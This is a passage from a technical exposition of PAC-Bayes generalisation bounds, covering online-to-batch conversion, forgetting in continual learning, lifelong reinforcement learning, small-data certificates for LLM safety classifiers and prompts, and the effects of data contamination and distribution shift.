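Every predictor has an expected cost of zero on an unseen example, so the player's expected cost is also zero. By the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, the last term adds at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. A strategy with small regret is therefore enough to bound the generalisation gap. The bound doesn't require anyone to play the game, which would be impossible because the costs include the unknown risks.

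Exponential weights is a standard strategy. The player starts with P₁ = P and after each round multiplies the weight of every predictor by e^(−ηc_i(h)), where η is a positive constant, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Three facts give its regret:

1. The scaling factor in round i is the average of e^(−ηc_i) under P_i. The product of these factors over all rounds is E_P[e^(−η(c₁ + … + c_m))].
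2. Costs lie between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality the logarithm of each factor is at most η²/2 minus η times the player's cost in that round.
3. By the change-of-measure inequality, −η times the total cost of Q is at most KL(Q||P) plus the logarithm of the product in the first step.

Together they show that the regret is at most KL(Q||P)/η + ηm/2, and so

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + KL(Q||P)/(ηm) + η/2 + √( ln(1/δ)/(2m) ).

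With the best η, the two middle terms add up to √(2KL(Q||P)/m). This has the same form as McAllester's bound, but the KL part is twice as large. For a KL of 20 nats and 1,000 examples, the margin is 0.24, compared with 0.12 from McAllester's bound. The learner also needs a grid of values for η, as for Catoni's λ. Lugosi and Neu state a version with McAllester's constant, but their proof uses η/8 in place of η/2, which requires costs that span a range of 1, and the costs here can span a range of 2.

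The method's main strength is that any strategy with a known regret bound yields a generalisation bound. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, uses strategies that need no η, which avoids the grid. Lugosi and Neu derive a bound of this kind with a margin of

√( (3KL(Q||P) + 9)/m ) + √( ln(1/δ)/(2m) ).

This bound has no term in ln m, which nearly all other PAC-Bayes bounds have. But its constants are so large that, with a divergence of 20 nats, it would need more than 10^100 examples to beat McAllester's bound. All these conversions use an ordinary sample of independent examples, which only the imaginary player sees one at a time.

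## What can be guaranteed about old tasks after new ones are learned?

The sequential bounds in the previous section are for batches of data from one task. When a learner moves on to a different task, it may get worse at the earlier ones. A company that retrains its spam filter for a new customer, for example, may find that the filter now misclassifies the first customer's messages. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, study a learner that meets T tasks in order and keeps only its latest posterior. Let Q_t be the posterior after task t, and R_i(Q) the risk of Q on task i. They define three quantities:

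- Forward transfer is R_t(Q_t), the risk on a task just after learning it.
- Backward transfer is R_i(Q_T), the risk on an earlier task i after learning all T tasks.
- Forgetting is the difference R_i(Q_T) − R_i(Q_i).

Lower values are better for all three. If the filter's error rate for the first customer rises from 5 to 12 per cent, backward transfer is 0.12 and forgetting is 0.07. Forgetting is negative if learning later tasks lowers the error rate on earlier ones. Low forgetting is not enough to make a filter good, since one that guesses throughout has zero forgetting.

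### Future tasks that are not independent

The bounds for unseen tasks assume that all tasks are drawn independently from one task environment. *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* (Pentina and Lampert, 2015) relaxes this assumption in two ways.

In the first setting, tasks come from one environment but may depend on each other. The paper's example is predicting the outcomes of chess games, where two games are dependent if they share a player. The proof divides the tasks into groups of mutually independent tasks, applies the usual argument to each group and averages the results. If this takes w groups, the bound for T tasks is the same as for T/w independent ones, apart from a small logarithmic term. If each of 1,000 games shares a player with at most four others, five groups are enough, so the games count as at least 200 independent ones. For the twenty hospitals in two chains, each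 group can contain only one hospital from each chain. This requires ten groups, so the hospitals count as two independent ones.

In the second setting, the environment changes. A single prior may stop being useful, so the learner looks for a good transfer algorithm, which learns each task from that task's examples and those of the previous task. The main assumption is that each candidate algorithm has the same expected risk at every step, regardless of what happened two or more steps earlier. The bound then limits the expected risk on the next task, and the uncertainty about the algorithm shrinks like 1/√(T−1).

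Pentina and Lampert illustrate this with linear classifiers in two dimensions, where the data rotate by 30 degrees from each task to the next. The transfer algorithm rotates the previous task's examples by some angle and adds them to the current ones. With ten examples per task and between two and eleven earlier tasks, choosing the angle by minimising the bound gave an average test error of 14.2 per cent, compared with 15.0 per cent for learning each task alone and 13.5 per cent for using the correct angle. The bound was vacuous, because even with eleven tasks and δ = 0.05, the terms that do not depend on the angle or the classifiers add up to 1.48.

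A NeurIPS reviewer called the assumption of constant performance very restrictive. Pentina and Lampert replied that it has to hold only in expectation, and that changes between tasks can be large as long as they are consistent. In the example, the assumption holds because the rotation is always the same. If the rotation sped up, an angle that worked for past tasks would be wrong for the next one.

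### Lifelong reinforcement learning

*Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent that learns a stream of tasks by trial and error. Policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state, replace predictors. The loss is minus the total reward over H steps, where the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) had studied a simpler setting, in which actions do not affect later states.

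Their algorithm, EPIC, keeps a distribution over policies. It collects N tasks in memory, updates the distribution by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, moves the prior part of the way towards the new posterior and clears the memory. In terms of δ, one part of the bound's margin is

2H √( N ln(2/δ) / T ).

This depends on the number of updates, T/N, rather than the number of tasks. With 2,000 tasks, N = 25 and δ = 0.05, it is 43 per cent of the largest possible total reward.

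The other part of the bound depends on how far the policy distribution moves between updates, divided by the square root of s_min, the smallest positive probability that any of the policy distributions gives to any event. The tested version of EPIC uses Gaussians, which give some events arbitrarily small positive probabilities, so s_min is zero and the bound is infinite.

The theorem also doesn't cover forgetting. It bounds an average over the whole sequence, where performance on each block of tasks is measured only for the policies the agent used at the time. The final policy could therefore still do badly on the first block.

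In experiments with 1,000 or 2,000 tasks, the agent controlled simulated robots, and either gravity or the robots' body parts changed from task to task. On most benchmarks, EPIC earned more reward than five other lifelong learning methods and more than learning each task from scratch. Removing the KL penalty lowered the reward and made it more variable. Zhang and colleagues measured the reward on new tasks as they arrived, so the results are evidence of fast adaptation rather than of remembering old tasks.

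### A bound on the old task's risk

Friedman and Meir bound the risk on old tasks directly. Take two tasks. The learner has a posterior Q_old from the old task and uses it as the prior for Q_new. Write R_old and R_new for the risks on the two tasks, and r_new for the training error on the new one. In the change-of-measure inequality, let

φ(h) = λ( R_old(h) − r_new(h) ).

With Q_old as the prior and Q_new as the posterior, dividing by λ and rearranging gives

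R_old(Q_new) ≤ r_new(Q_new) + KL(Q_new||Q_old)/λ + (1/λ) ln E_{Q_old}[ e^(λ(R_old(h) − r_new(h))) ].

Subtracting R_old(Q_old) from both sides turns this into a bound on forgetting. The bound has no failure probability because the change-of-measure inequality involves no randomness. The first two terms are the training error on the new task and the distance from the old posterior. The last term measures how differently the predictors in Q_old perform on the two tasks. It is large if Q_old contains predictors that do well on the new task but badly on the old one.

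For example, suppose Q_old puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on a predictor with a risk of 0.05 on the old task and 0.5 on the new one. The remaining 0.1 per cent is on a predictor with a risk of 0.5 on the old task and 0.05 on the new one. Let λ = 100, and suppose the new task's training errors equal its risks. If the learner moves all the weight to the second predictor, the bound's three terms are 0.05, 0.07 and 0.38. They add up to 0.5, which equals the learner's risk on the old task after the move. If the learner keeps Q_old unchanged, its risk on the old task stays at 0.05, but the bound is 0.88.

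The disagreement term contains R_old(h), the true risk on the old task, for every predictor in Q_old. A learner that has deleted the old examples can't calculate this from new data. Replacing r_new with R_new inside the exponential doesn't remove the problem. It gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the new sample and for all Q_new at once,

R_old(Q_new) ≤ r_new(Q_new) + ( KL(Q_new||Q_old) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + λ/(8m) + D,

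where D = (1/λ) ln E_{Q_old}[ e^(λ(R_old(h) − R_new(h))) ].

If the tasks are identical, D is zero and the bound reduces to Catoni's linear bound. Otherwise D is unknown, but it does not depend on Q_new, so the learner can ignore it when choosing a posterior. The remaining terms form the usual objective for learning a new task from an inherited prior, in which only the KL term guards against forgetting the old task.

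A learner that still has its old certificate can calculate a cruder limit. By the data processing inequality,

kl( R_old(Q_new) | R_old(Q_old) ) ≤ KL(Q_new||Q_old).

Suppose the old certificate was 0.05. If the posterior moves by 0.1 nats, its risk on the old task is at most 0.17. If it moves by 1 nat, the bound rises to 0.56, and beyond 3 nats the bound is vacuous. For Gaussians with noise level σ, a move of 0.1 nats shifts the centre by less than half of σ in total. Without old data or assumptions about the tasks, this guarantee is therefore useful only if the posterior hardly moves.

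A learner that has kept labelled test examples from the old task can use a test-set bound instead of the other two bounds, and the margin of a test-set bound doesn't depend on how far the posterior has moved.

### When do Gibbs posteriors forget?

Friedman and Meir also ask when forgetting should be low. Their results assume that the learner uses the Gibbs posterior with Q_old as its prior, which minimises the objective above. Averaged over new samples, its risk satisfies

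R_old(Q_new) ≤ R_new(Q_old) + D + λ/(8m).

The first term on the right is the old posterior's risk on the new task. If the old posterior already transfers well and D is small, the learner will forget little of the old task. For example, if every predictor's risk differs by at most ε between the tasks, expected forgetting is at most 2ε + λ/(8m). Friedman and Meir require only that D be at most ε, which is not enough because the new task could still be much harder for Q_old than the old one.

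They then try to replace D with a difference between average risks under the original prior P. With unlimited data, their formula is

R_old(Q_new) − R_new(Q_old) ≤ R_old(P) − R_new(P).

They conclude that problems with good forward transfer also have low forgetting. This is true when the two tasks have the same distribution, but the formula fails in general. Suppose P puts 90 per cent of its weight on a predictor with a risk of 0.1 on the old task and 1 on the new one, and 10 per cent on a predictor that is perfect on both. With a large λ, the learner soon puts nearly all the weight on the perfect predictor, so the left-hand side is about zero, while the right-hand side is 0.09 − 0.90 = −0.81. The mistake in the derivation is that it uses Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction.

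Their results on covariance do not have this problem. Each task multiplies a predictor's weight by e^(−λ × its training error). Consider the covariance of the two tasks' factors over predictors drawn from P. If it is not negative, then, on average over samples of the old task,

R_old(Q_new) ≤ R_old(P) + λ/(8m).

This bound is weak because R_old(P) is the risk before any learning. But an earlier line of the proof has −(1/λ) ln E_P[e^(−λr_old)] in place of R_old(P). Apart from the confidence term, this expression is the smallest value of Catoni's bound for learning the old task alone. In the earlier example with two predictors, 500 examples and λ = 100, it equals 0.032, while R_old(P) is 0.275.

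The result extends to any number of tasks, in any order, if the same λ applies to each task and each task's factor has non-negative covariance with the product of the others. The bound does not get worse as tasks are added. After T tasks, the exact Gibbs posterior is the prior times e^(−λ(r₁ + … + r_T)), the same posterior the learner would have obtained from all the data at once. But with a neural network, the learner can usually store only an approximation to this posterior, such as a Gaussian, so the result does not carry over directly.

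A negative covariance means that predictors suited to one task tend to do badly on the other. In the extreme case, the new task has the same inputs as the old one but with the two labels swapped. A predictor with a risk of 0.05 on the new task then has a risk of 0.95 on the old one, so no single predictor can do well on both. Friedman and Meir conclude that learning without forgetting is impossible under negative covariance unless the prior is already nearly optimal.

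A strongly positive covariance gives a better guarantee. If the covariance is at least e^(−c), the bound becomes λ/(8m) + c/λ, which vanishes as m grows if λ grows like √m. With c = 2, m = 10,000 and λ = 400, the bound is 0.01. However, this requires the prior to put about 13 per cent of its weight on predictors whose training errors on the two tasks add up to less than 0.02, which leaves little to learn.

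### Experiments with up to 100 tasks

Friedman and Meir's algorithm learns each task by minimising the training error plus the KL divergence between the new posterior and the prior, divided by λ. The prior is the posterior from the previous task. The posteriors are Gaussians over the weights of a network with shared lower layers and a separate output layer for each task.

The synthetic benchmarks had 100 tasks with 2,000 examples each. The inputs had ten features, and a line in the plane of the first two separated the classes. Depending on the benchmark, this line stayed within 10 degrees of a fixed direction, turned by up to 10 degrees per task, or jumped by 90 degrees halfway through the tasks. Another 80 tasks were based on MNIST, with 60,000 images each. In permuted MNIST, each task shuffled the pixels differently. In split MNIST, each task was to separate a random half of the digits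 from the rest.

The table gives averages over the earlier tasks, in per cent. The first column of figures is the final error minus forgetting.

| Tasks | Error just after learning | Final error | Bound on final error | Forgetting | Bound on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 14.7 | 3.2 | 5.3 | −11.5 | −9.4 |
| Gradual shift | 13.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | −10.6 | −8.6 |
| 90-degree shift | 17.6 | 10.2 | 12.0 | −7.4 | −5.6 |
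| Permuted MNIST | 28.1 | 21.2 | 22.8 | −6.9 | −5.2 |
| Split MNIST | 28.6 | 18.4 | 21.9 | −10.2 | −6.8 |

Forgetting was negative on every benchmark, probably because the shared layers improved as more tasks arrived. The networks did poorly on many tasks at first, so they had a lot of room to improve. A baseline that minimised only the training error did somewhat worse on the synthetic tasks, with final errors of 5.4, 4.3 and 11.7 per cent, and about equally well on MNIST. After the 90-degree jump, the bound on forgetting rose sharply because both the KL divergence and the disagreement term increased.

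The bounds are only about two to four percentage points above the measured errors, but as computed they are not guarantees, because Friedman and Meir evaluated the disagreement term on test sets from all the old tasks and treated the errors on them as the true risks. Anyone with these test sets can measure the final error directly. With MNIST's 10,000 test images, a test-set bound would add 1.2 percentage points to that error at δ = 0.05, while the forgetting bound for permuted MNIST adds 1.6 points before any allowance for sampling error.

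### Training on old data

Old examples are also useful for training. In *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) analyse replay, in which the learner stores some examples of each task and trains on them together with the new ones. They argue that Friedman and Meir's bound easily becomes vacuous because of its term for the distance between tasks. For example, if the second task's inputs are s times as large as the first's, a distance based on squared error grows like s², even though the same function may solve both tasks.

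One analysis assumes that a single function is correct for every task, and that each task's inputs are a fixed transformation of earlier ones. If the learner stores n examples per task, the average squared error over all T tasks shrinks like 1/(Tn), up to logarithmic factors, so the guarantee improves as the learner learns more tasks. The bound depends only logarithmically on s.

They also study distillation, in which the learner stores old inputs and trains the new network to match the old network's outputs on them. This guarantee gives each task a quarter of the weight of the next one, so a task ten steps back has about a millionth of the latest task's weight. They chose these weights to keep the bound from growing exponentially, so some of the decay may come from the proof. Both results require more stored examples per task than the model has parameters, so they don't apply to most modern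 networks.

Under strong assumptions, a learner can avoid forgetting without storing anything. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer and tasks whose clusters of data lie in orthogonal directions. For K tasks in d dimensions, forgetting vanishes as d grows if each task has about d²K examples, the network has about d⁸K⁴ hidden units, and training stops after about d² steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, five tasks in ten dimensions would require 500 examples each and 62 billion hidden units. The result explains why very wide networks and early stopping can reduce forgetting, but it requires far more hidden units than practical networks have.

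Replay can also slow down learning on the current task. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) compared training on all data so far with starting afresh on each task, using the same amount of computation per step. They measured average performance on the current task during training. Training on all the data was more accurate on CLEAR, a set of photographs from 2004 to 2014 whose classes change gradually, at 68.1 per cent compared with 46.5. It was less accurate than starting afresh on five unrelated image datasets, at 43.0 per cent compared with 47.0, and had a lower success rate on ten robot tasks, at 27.4 per cent compared with 51.4.

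Training on old data gives the learner a head start on a new task, but if the tasks conflict, compromising between them can raise its final error. Suppose the head start lowers the sum of the error rates over all training steps by 300, but the final error rate is 0.1 higher. Old data then help only if the task lasts fewer than 3,000 steps. This comparison ignores the value of remembering old tasks, and Lanzillota and colleagues accept that training on all the data remains the standard where memory matters for its own sake. A learner can avoid the conflict by keeping old examples only for testing, which still shows how much it has forgotten and doesn't slow its training.

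## What do the bounds say when there are few examples?

A company that has labelled only a few dozen messages can compute any of the bounds above, but with so little data the confidence term alone makes up much of the result. Suppose a filter makes no training errors and the posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence is zero. The Seeger–Maurer bound is then 1 − e^(−b), with b = ln(2√m/δ)/m. The test-set bound for a filter that makes no errors on m held-out examples is 1 − δ^(1/m). The table gives both at δ = 0.05, along with the Seeger–Maurer bound when the KL divergence is 20 nats.

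| Examples | Test-set bound | Seeger–Maurer, KL = 0 | Seeger–Maurer, KL = 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

No method can improve on the test-set column without further assumptions. A filter with an error rate of 45 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of classifying five random messages all correctly, so five successes can't rule out that error rate with 95 per cent confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 5 per cent takes 59 held-out examples without a mistake, or 119 under the Seeger–Maurer bound with zero divergence. A better prior, such as one learned from related tasks, can lower the last column towards the third, but not below it.

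Training errors raise the bound further. In the running example, with a training error of 0.02 and a divergence of 20 nats, the bound is 0.071 with 1,000 examples and 0.29 with 100.

Part of the gap between PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds comes from the PAC-Bayes proof. Suppose a filter makes one error on 20 examples. The exact test-set bound, which uses the binomial distribution, is 0.22. Its simpler Chernoff form, kl(r(h)|R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, gives 0.26, and the Seeger–Maurer bound with zero divergence gives 0.35. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* proves that the standard PAC-Bayes argument can do no better on average than the Seeger–Maurer bound without its ln(2√m) term. When the posterior equals the prior, that reduced bound is the Chernoff bound, so matching the exact test-set bound would take a different kind of proof.

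### Describing only the adaptation

A learner who starts from a pretrained model has to describe only the change to it, at 0.69 nats per bit. If a very small change is enough, even a few hundred examples can give an informative certificate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) tests this on safety classifiers, which are language models that read a prompt, a chatbot's response or both and decide whether the content is unsafe. The paper adapts five existing classifiers, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to the safety policies of four datasets.

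Their smallest adaptation, LoRA-GT, learns as little as one number for each layer of the network. Fixed random matrices turn that number into a change to all the layer's weight matrices. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has 32 layers, so the 32 numbers take 64 bits when rounded to 2 bits each. An earlier version of the method also stored a 16-bit scale for every layer, which brought the total to 576 bits. LoRA-GT stores a single 16-bit scale for the whole network, so its total is 80 bits.

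Using the shorter code makes a large difference on Egida, the smallest dataset, which has 792 training examples. Recording the length of the description adds 16 bits to the longer code and 11 to the shorter one, so the divergences are 410 and 63 nats. If the training error were 0.10 in both cases, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.59 for the longer code, which is worse than guessing between "safe" and "unsafe", and 0.27 for the shorter one.

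The next table gives the published results as percentage ranges across the five classifiers. LoRA-XS is an intermediate method that learns a small square matrix for each weight matrix.

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-XS | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2 | 14.3–20.4 | 96.1–99.6 | 36.0–39.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6 | 13.4–20.2 | 88.5–96.5 | 25.8–30.5 |
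| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8 | 13.9–28.2 | 31.5–39.7 | 17.8–32.2 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6 | 16.2–21.3 | 21.3–24.3 | 16.9–22.6 |

Standard LoRA's certificates were vacuous in every case. On BeaverTails, its descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The shortest takes 1.8 nats per example, which would put the bound above 0.84 even if the classifier made no training errors. LoRA-GT's certificates on the same dataset were less than two percentage points above its test errors.

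The size of the classifier mattered much less than the size of the adaptation. On Egida, the certificates for the smallest and largest Qwen3Guard models were 36.7 and 36.0 per cent. On average, coarser rounding of the stored numbers gave tighter certificates on the two small datasets, while finer rounding did so on the two large ones. Going from 2 to 4 bits per number adds 64 bits (44 nats) to the 80-bit description, which is 0.056 nats per example on Egida but only 0.00015 on BeaverTails.

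On Egida, the compact classifiers made 1.3 to 2 times as many test errors as those adapted with standard LoRA, although Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as generally slight. One classifier's error rate on Aegis rose from 11.8 to 28.2 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard had an Egida certificate of 38.2 per cent. By the same formula, this implies a training error of roughly 17 to 19 per cent, well above the 10 per cent in the worked example.

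If the classifier were left unadapted, all 792 examples could serve as a test set, and it would get the same certificate of 38.2 per cent if it misclassified 34 per cent of them. So adaptation improves the guarantee only if the original classifier misclassifies more than 34 per cent of them.

### Prompts with a language model as prior

A learner can also adapt a model by changing only its prompt. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt as that prompt's prior weight. Ordinary-sounding prompts therefore give a smaller KL divergence than strange ones.

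They applied this to CLIP, a pretrained model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions of the classes. A search over descriptions for CIFAR-10 gave a certificate of 6.3 per cent, with a test error of 2.8 per cent. For ImageNet, existing handwritten descriptions had a certificate of 31.9 per cent and a test error of 25.6 per cent. These certificates are far tighter than those for networks trained from scratch, because CLIP's pretraining adds nothing to the bound.

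The CIFAR-10 certificate rose to 63.4 per cent with 20 images per class, or 200 in total. That figure implies a divergence of about 140 nats for the ten descriptions. Akinwande and colleagues used McAllester's bound; inverting the kl exactly instead would lower the certificate to about 57 per cent.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to tighten such bounds with a more informative prior. The task was to detect hate speech in online comments with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Before computing a prompt's probability, they gave the language model a short text stating that the prompt would be about classifying hate speech, which made relevant prompts more likely. For the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", the divergence fell from 39.6 to 26.9 nats.

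An automated search then edited prompts for 200 steps, minimising the bound in most runs and maximising accuracy in one. The researchers used 150 to 300 examples and δ = 0.1. The error rates and certificates below are percentages.

| What the search optimised | Text that defined the prior | KL (nats) | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | None | 44.5 | 14.9 | 88.2 |
| Bound | Handwritten description of the task | 17.4 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
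| Bound | Text fitted to earlier prompts | 28.9 | 10.4 | 69.5 |
| Accuracy | Handwritten description of the task | 83.3 | 14.1 | vacuous |

The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has the best certificate. Its certificate shows that a well-chosen prior can make a bound informative at this sample size, although the bound is still four times the test error. The confidence intervals for the test errors all overlap, so the experiment is only weak evidence that minimising the bound produces better prompts.

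The certificates themselves also have problems. The paper's formula gives 61 per cent for the best prompt with 160 examples, the number used to compare the prompts on equal terms. It would need about 250 examples to give 46.8 per cent. But the formula is the loose one by Tolstikhin and Seldin, and inverting the kl exactly would give 37 per cent with 160 examples. The search also tested promising prompts on more examples than others, so the sample size depended on earlier results, which violates the assumption behind a bound for a fixed sample size.

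A more serious problem is that the fitted prior may have depended on the sample. Madras and colleagues built it from prompts that an earlier run on the same task had found, and they describe no separate data for that run. If the two runs shared examples, the 69.5 per cent is not a valid certificate.

Bounding the error rate of a prompt that somebody wrote before looking at the data requires no prior. If the handwritten prompt above made errors on 14.4 per cent of 160 examples, which is close to its test error, the Chernoff bound would certify an error rate of at most 21 per cent at the same confidence.

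### Holding data out or using all of it

On large datasets, test-set bounds are tighter than almost all the published certificates with data-dependent priors. When examples are scarce, holding some out for testing harms the predictor more, because it has less to learn from. A full-data certificate lets the predictor train on every example but has to include the KL divergence.

A simple calculation shows how the two compare. Suppose the predictor makes no errors on either its training or its held-out examples. A test set of h examples gives the same bound as a full-data certificate on m examples when

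h = m ln(1/δ) / ( KL + ln(2√m/δ) ).

With 100 examples and a divergence of 20 nats, h is about 12. If the learner can hold out more than 12 examples without making the predictor worse, the test-set bound is tighter. If the divergence is 4 nats instead, h rises to 30. For the 80-bit adaptation with 792 examples, h is only 34. Full-data certificates are therefore most competitive when the divergence is a few nats, or when holding out any examples would make the predictor worse.

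*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* compared PAC-Bayes and test-set bounds on artificial classification tasks with one input feature and 30 or 60 examples each. The researchers used 80,000 practice tasks to tune the learning algorithm, the prior and the bound, so that each approach could do as well as possible. The tightest guarantee came from training on 40 per cent of the examples and applying the exact test-set bound to the rest. But the resulting classifier's true error rate was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier with the same split, because the PAC-Bayes posterior could learn from all the examples.

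Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about the bounds in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on four standard datasets after removing up to 98 per cent of the data. On the two smallest, which then had 92 and 75 examples, the test-set bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes certificates were below 0.2 and 0.5 respectively.

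However, they held out only a tenth of the data for the test-set bounds, so the test sets had fewer than ten examples. At their confidence level, a perfect score on nine examples certifies an error rate of at most 0.31. They report similar results with a fifth held out, but that is still fewer than 20 examples. For the PAC-Bayes method, by comparison, they set aside between a fifth and a half of the data to compute the certificate and trained the prior on the rest. If they had held out half of the 92 examples for the test-set bound, a network that made five errors on those 46 would have had a bound of about 0.26.

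The PAC-Bayes figures also require some caution. To get a certificate below 0.2 on at most 46 examples, the network can make no more than about one error, which is surprisingly good with so little data. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried several splits and kept the one with the best certificate, which requires a small union-bound correction. I think their experiment mainly shows that a tenth of a tiny dataset is too small a test set.

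Lamb and colleagues varied the held-out share between 0.1 and 50 per cent. When the share was very small, the full-data certificate was tighter than the test-set bound, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The test-set bound became tighter at a share of about 10 per cent on the two small datasets and 1 per cent on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within three percentage points of each other.

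Holding out a tenth of Egida would leave 713 examples for training and 79 for testing. If standard LoRA still had an error rate of 10 per cent, the Chernoff bound on the held-out examples would be about 20 per cent. That is a little over half of LoRA-GT's certificate, and it would apply to a more accurate classifier. Pretraining makes holding out data more attractive because the adapted model often needs few examples. For CLIP, searching for prompts with 1,000 images, 2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set, raised the error by less than two percentage points. With only 200 images, the test error was 13.8 per cent instead of 2.8, so holding out images from a set that small would increase the error more.

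A learner can also use a full-data certificate to choose between models without a validation set. On each dataset, Lamb and colleagues chose among nine versions of LoRA-GT, first by certificate and then by error on a held-out tenth of the data. The average test errors were close, at 21.7 per cent with the certificate and 20.9 per cent with held-out error. But on Egida, choosing by certificate gave a test error of 20.4 per cent instead of 16.8, because the bound led them to choose a version with a shorter description.

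### When pretraining has seen the sample

All the certificates for pretrained models require the pretraining to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. If a safety classifier had memorised the 792 Egida examples and their labels during pretraining, it would classify them all correctly without any adaptation. The Seeger–Maurer formula would then give an upper bound of 0.9 per cent on its error rate, however badly the classifier handled new conversations. A held-out test set from the same collection would be just as misleading.

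Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of the classifiers having been trained on their benchmarks. That is not strong assurance, since BeaverTails, for example, had been public for about two years when Qwen3Guard appeared in 2025. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about CLIP, whose training data are not public. They cite an analysis by CLIP's developers that found only a small effect from overlap with test sets, but overlap violates the theorem's assumption even if its average effect is small. The safest remedy is to compute the certificate on examples collected after pretraining ended.

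### When the data change

A certificate also stops applying when new data come from a different distribution. For the safety classifiers, that distribution depends on the users' prompts and the chatbot that answers them. The Egida responses came from ten language models, so the certificate covers the mixture of their responses, not any single model.

Reweighting can correct for some changes by giving more weight to the kinds of examples that have become more common. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on requests to a virtual assistant, using classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose from about 6 per cent in the original pool to 30 per cent, only 75.3 per cent of accepted answers were still right. Exact reweighting brought this back to 93.5 per cent, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of requests.

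Reweighting by the inputs can't help if the same inputs now have different correct labels, for instance because a company has changed its safety policy. Detecting the change requires new labels. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) found a related limit for a PAC-Bayes bound that corrects for changes in the inputs. The bound failed when the proportions of the labels also changed, and the pattern of failures matched the size of the change.

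New labels are more useful for checking an existing classifier than for training one. If the classifier makes 16 errors on 100 new test examples, the Chernoff bound on its error rate is 26 per cent, which is tighter than any of the LoRA-GT certificates computed from the 792 Egida examples.

### Loose bounds on good predictors

As with the threshold classifiers, a high bound doesn't mean that a predictor will do badly. Akinwande and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image features, using the same 200 CIFAR-10 images as for the prompts. Its bound was 2.59, which is vacuous, but its test error was only 3.8 per cent. The prompts had an informative bound of 63.4 per cent and a test error of 13.8 per cent, so choosing the predictor with the lower bound would have led to more than three times as many mistakes.
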